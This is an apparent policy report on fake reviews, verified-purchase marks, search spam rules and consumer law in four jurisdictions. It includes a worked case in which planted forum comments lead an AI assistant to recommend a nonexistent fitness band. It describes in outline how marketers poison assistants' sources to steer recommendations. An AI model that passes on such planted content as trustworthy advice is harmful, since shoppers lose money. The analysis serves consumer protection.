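A verified-purchase mark means a platform has matched a review to an order. It is the simplest form of provenance, a record of where content came from. The mark does not show that the reviewer liked the product or wrote freely, because a seller can refund the buyer in exchange for five stars or order the product through accounts it controls.

The verified mark mainly makes fake reviews more expensive. AI has made the text almost free, but a verified review also requires an order, a payment and usually a parcel. The small shift that Lerman and colleagues found in Trustpilot's unverified ratings fits this explanation, but it is only indirect evidence that verification discourages fakes.

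Badges for active reviewers are weaker evidence, because people can earn them by writing more reviews. Max Spero, the head of the AI detection company Pangram Labs, said that many AI-written comments on Yelp seemed to come from users trying to qualify for its "Elite" badge.

Even a reliable verified-purchase mark protects an assistant's users only if it reaches the model. ChatGPT's review summaries draw on public websites, and a summary of fifty reviews can easily omit that only ten are linked to an order. Assistants could keep that information by reporting verified and unverified reviews separately.

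#### Action against brokers

Review brokers recruit people to post paid reviews, often through private social media groups. Amazon, Yelp and Google have sued brokers, and in 2022 Amazon took action against the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups. These cases can close groups and make running one riskier, but a broker can start again under another name. The number of closed groups doesn't show whether the share of fake reviews has fallen.

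The evidence is better for systems that look for links between accounts, such as JD.com's. Brokers can respond by using more people and spacing out their orders, which again costs money.

Shopify bans apps that produce fake reviews or false notices that someone has just bought a product, and it recommends checking apps for code that generates random sales figures (Shopify). The ban applies to apps, so a shop owner could still type invented testimonials into a web page.

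#### Reddit and search engines

After Reddit removes covert marketing, the search engine or assistant also has to drop its old copies. Assistants kept citing OtterlyAI's artificial communities for weeks after Reddit had deleted them.

Search engines have their own rules. Google's spam policies prohibit three practices that matter here:

- scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI write them;
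- site reputation abuse, in which someone publishes material on an established site to exploit that site's good ranking;
- expired domain abuse, in which someone buys an abandoned address and fills it with low-value content to profit from its history.

Google reported that its March 2024 changes reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, but that figure does not measure fake shops. An operator can stay below the threshold by publishing a few well-written articles on different sites; the Apollo-9 demonstration needed only 13 articles.

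These rules can hurt legitimate publishers too. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news sites that carry content from commercial partners. A Google penalty may also have little effect on an assistant that uses a different index or ranks the same pages differently.

### What the law bans and who is liable

A platform's rules bind only its users. Consumer law covers any business that deceives shoppers, but lawmakers wrote it mostly with sellers, reviewers and marketplaces in mind.

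#### United States

The Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It prohibits businesses from creating or selling reviews attributed to people who do not exist, who never used the product, or whose experience differed from the one described. A business may not buy such reviews of its own products if it knew or should have known that they were false. The rule also prohibits businesses from paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and from presenting review sites they control as independent.

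The rule defines reviews and testimonials separately. A consumer review has to appear on a site that is at least partly dedicated to displaying reviews. A testimonial is a promotional message that people are likely to take as the opinion of another consumer. A planted forum comment may not count as a review, but it does count as a testimonial.

The FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate, from companies that knew or should have known they were breaking the rule. A platform does not break the rule just by hosting other people's fake reviews. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects websites from most liability for what their users post.

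The review rule largely does not cover an assistant's operator, because a recommendation from ChatGPT is not presented as a customer's experience. It is unsettled whether Section 230 protects sentences that a model composes, since the law covers information provided by someone else. The FTC could still use its general power against deceptive practices, for example if an operator falsely claimed to have verified every seller. Such a case is harder to bring against OpenAI because OpenAI says openly that it does not verify reviews.

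The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of third-party sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods totaling $5,000 or more in a year. Sellers with annual revenue of $20,000 or more on the marketplace must also disclose their identity and contact details to buyers.

Only sales for which the marketplace processes the payment count towards these thresholds. The Act therefore doesn't cover a fake shop with its own checkout, and it probably doesn't cover an assistant that only links to that shop. When OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout, ChatGPT became less like the services the Act regulates.

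American penalties so far have fallen on sellers and marketplaces:

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure Encapsulations | 2019 | The seller paid a website to post fake Amazon reviews of a weight-loss supplement | $12.8 million judgment, mostly suspended after a payment of $50,000 |
| The Bountiful Company | 2023 | The supplement maker merged Amazon listings so that new products inherited other products' reviews | $600,000 |
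| Temu | 2025 | The marketplace failed to give shoppers required seller details and a proper way to report suspicious sellers | $2 million |

The first two cases predate the review rule. The FTC left merged listings out of that rule, so it would still have to use its general powers against the practice. Makers of writing tools face less risk than they did in 2024, since the FTC has withdrawn its order against Rytr.

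#### United Kingdom

British law goes further. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, bans businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews and from hiding that a reviewer received an incentive. It also bans offering to do these things for other businesses. Anyone who publishes reviews commercially must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

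The duty on publishers covers "consumer review information", which the Act defines as information derived from reviews or influenced by them. Star averages clearly fit this definition, and an assistant's summary of what customers like about a fitness band seems to fit it equally well. If the CMA took that view, an operator would have to show that it took reasonable steps, and stating that it had not verified the reviews would not be enough. This is an inference from the Act's wording, and no court has settled it.

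The CMA's best-known cases on fake reviews began under older law, when it could not impose fines directly. Google formally committed in January 2025, and Amazon in June 2025, to strengthen their detection of fake reviews and penalise businesses that use them.

#### European Union

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has specifically prohibited false consumer reviews since May 2022. Businesses may not submit or commission them, or claim that reviews come from real buyers without taking reasonable steps to check. A business that shows reviews must explain whether and how it checks them. Shortly before these rules applied, national authorities examined 223 websites. For 144 of them, the authorities could not confirm that the trader was doing enough to ensure reviews were authentic.

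The Digital Services Act's trader traceability rules require an online marketplace to obtain a business's name, address, contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any company registration number before letting it sell. The marketplace must then make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable, for instance against official databases. Small marketplaces are exempt. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In June 2025 the European Commission made legally binding a set of commitments by AliExpress, including improvements to trader traceability.

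The traceability duty applies to platforms where consumers can conclude contracts with traders. An assistant that sends people elsewhere to buy is probably not covered, but one with a built-in checkout might be. The largest search engines have a broader duty to reduce risks to consumers, but that duty applies to an assistant only if the Commission has designated its search function as one of these engines.

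New EU product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, such as money paid for a wristband that doesn't exist.

#### China

China has no law specifically for GEO. Existing laws still prohibit most of what the March 2026 broadcast exposed, according to *Regulating AI Marketing in China* by GALA, an international network of advertising lawyers. The Advertising Law bans false claims and requires advertisements to be clearly labelled. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers fabricated transactions and reputation manipulation, and the Consumer Rights Protection Law gives buyers a right to truthful information.

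Of the four legal systems, China's places the most direct duties on the assistant's operator. According to GALA, the 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of public services to carry out security assessments, register their algorithms and ensure truthful output. Rules from 2022 require risk management for recommendation systems with significant social influence. GALA concludes that authorities could use these laws against an AI provider that fails to control the risks of false content.

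The State Administration for Market Regulation promised investigations within a day of the broadcast. *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (Zhang, 2026) lists food processors, clinics, an e-bike company and marketing firms among the targets, but no GEO seller. GALA expects further action because a similar broadcast about digital advertising a decade ago preceded several years of enforcement and a revised Advertising Law.

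Officials and experts have also proposed new rules, including a clause on AI data poisoning in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and credibility ratings for GEO services. Cheng reports that Song Xiangqing of the Commerce Economy Association of China suggested a "white list" of trusted information sources. Such a list would make planted articles on self-publishing sites far less useful, but it would also hide honest new businesses until a listed source wrote about them.

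### One invented brand under four legal systems

Suppose someone sets up an online shop for a fitness band called Pulsefern, which doesn't exist. An agency in another country posts a dozen forum comments, posing as satisfied customers. An AI assistant retrieves the comments, recommends the band and links to the shop, where a customer pays £80 and receives nothing.

| | Seller and agency | Forum | Assistant's operator |
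|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Liable for false testimonials and for deceiving the buyer | Generally protected by Section 230 | No specific duty to check the seller; protection for model-written text is unsettled |
| United Kingdom | Liable for commissioning and supplying fake reviews | Must take reasonable steps if it counts as a publisher of reviews | Possibly the same duty, if its summary counts as review information |
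| European Union | Liable for false reviews and for deceiving the buyer | Must act on reports of illegal content | No clear duty to identify the seller if the purchase happens elsewhere |
| China | Liable under advertising, competition and consumer law | May be liable for inadequate control of false content | Has duties concerning truthful output, but their application to GEO is largely untested |

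The seller and the agency have broken the law in all four places, but they can be hard to find. The shop may give a false address, and the agency may have used accounts that can't be traced to it. American law allows the FTC to pursue foreign companies that cause foreseeable harm in the United States, and British and EU consumer law can also apply to traders abroad who target local shoppers. Collecting a fine from an agency with no local assets usually depends on help from another country's authorities.

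The forum and the assistant's operator are easy to find, but neither wrote the false comments. The forum may have had no reason to suspect a dozen short comments. The operator turned them into a recommendation and added the link, but outside China no law in this comparison clearly requires it to check that Pulsefern exists. The identity checks in the INFORM Act and the Digital Services Act do not help either, because the sale took place on the seller's own website.

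Lawmakers could fill this gap by requiring an operator to check a seller's identity before showing a purchase link, or to remove a reported shop within a fixed time. Checking sellers first would protect the first customer as well as later ones, but small shops would bear much of the paperwork. Removing reported shops would burden honest shops less, provided they could appeal false reports from competitors.

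The buyer has a better chance of getting the money back through the bank than through any of these laws. British credit card companies share liability for many purchases over £100, but the band cost only £80. The buyer would therefore have to ask for a chargeback, which is a card network procedure and not a legal right. If the chargeback succeeds, the dispute also goes on the shop's merchant account record, but the agency keeps its fee and can reuse the forum accounts for another client.
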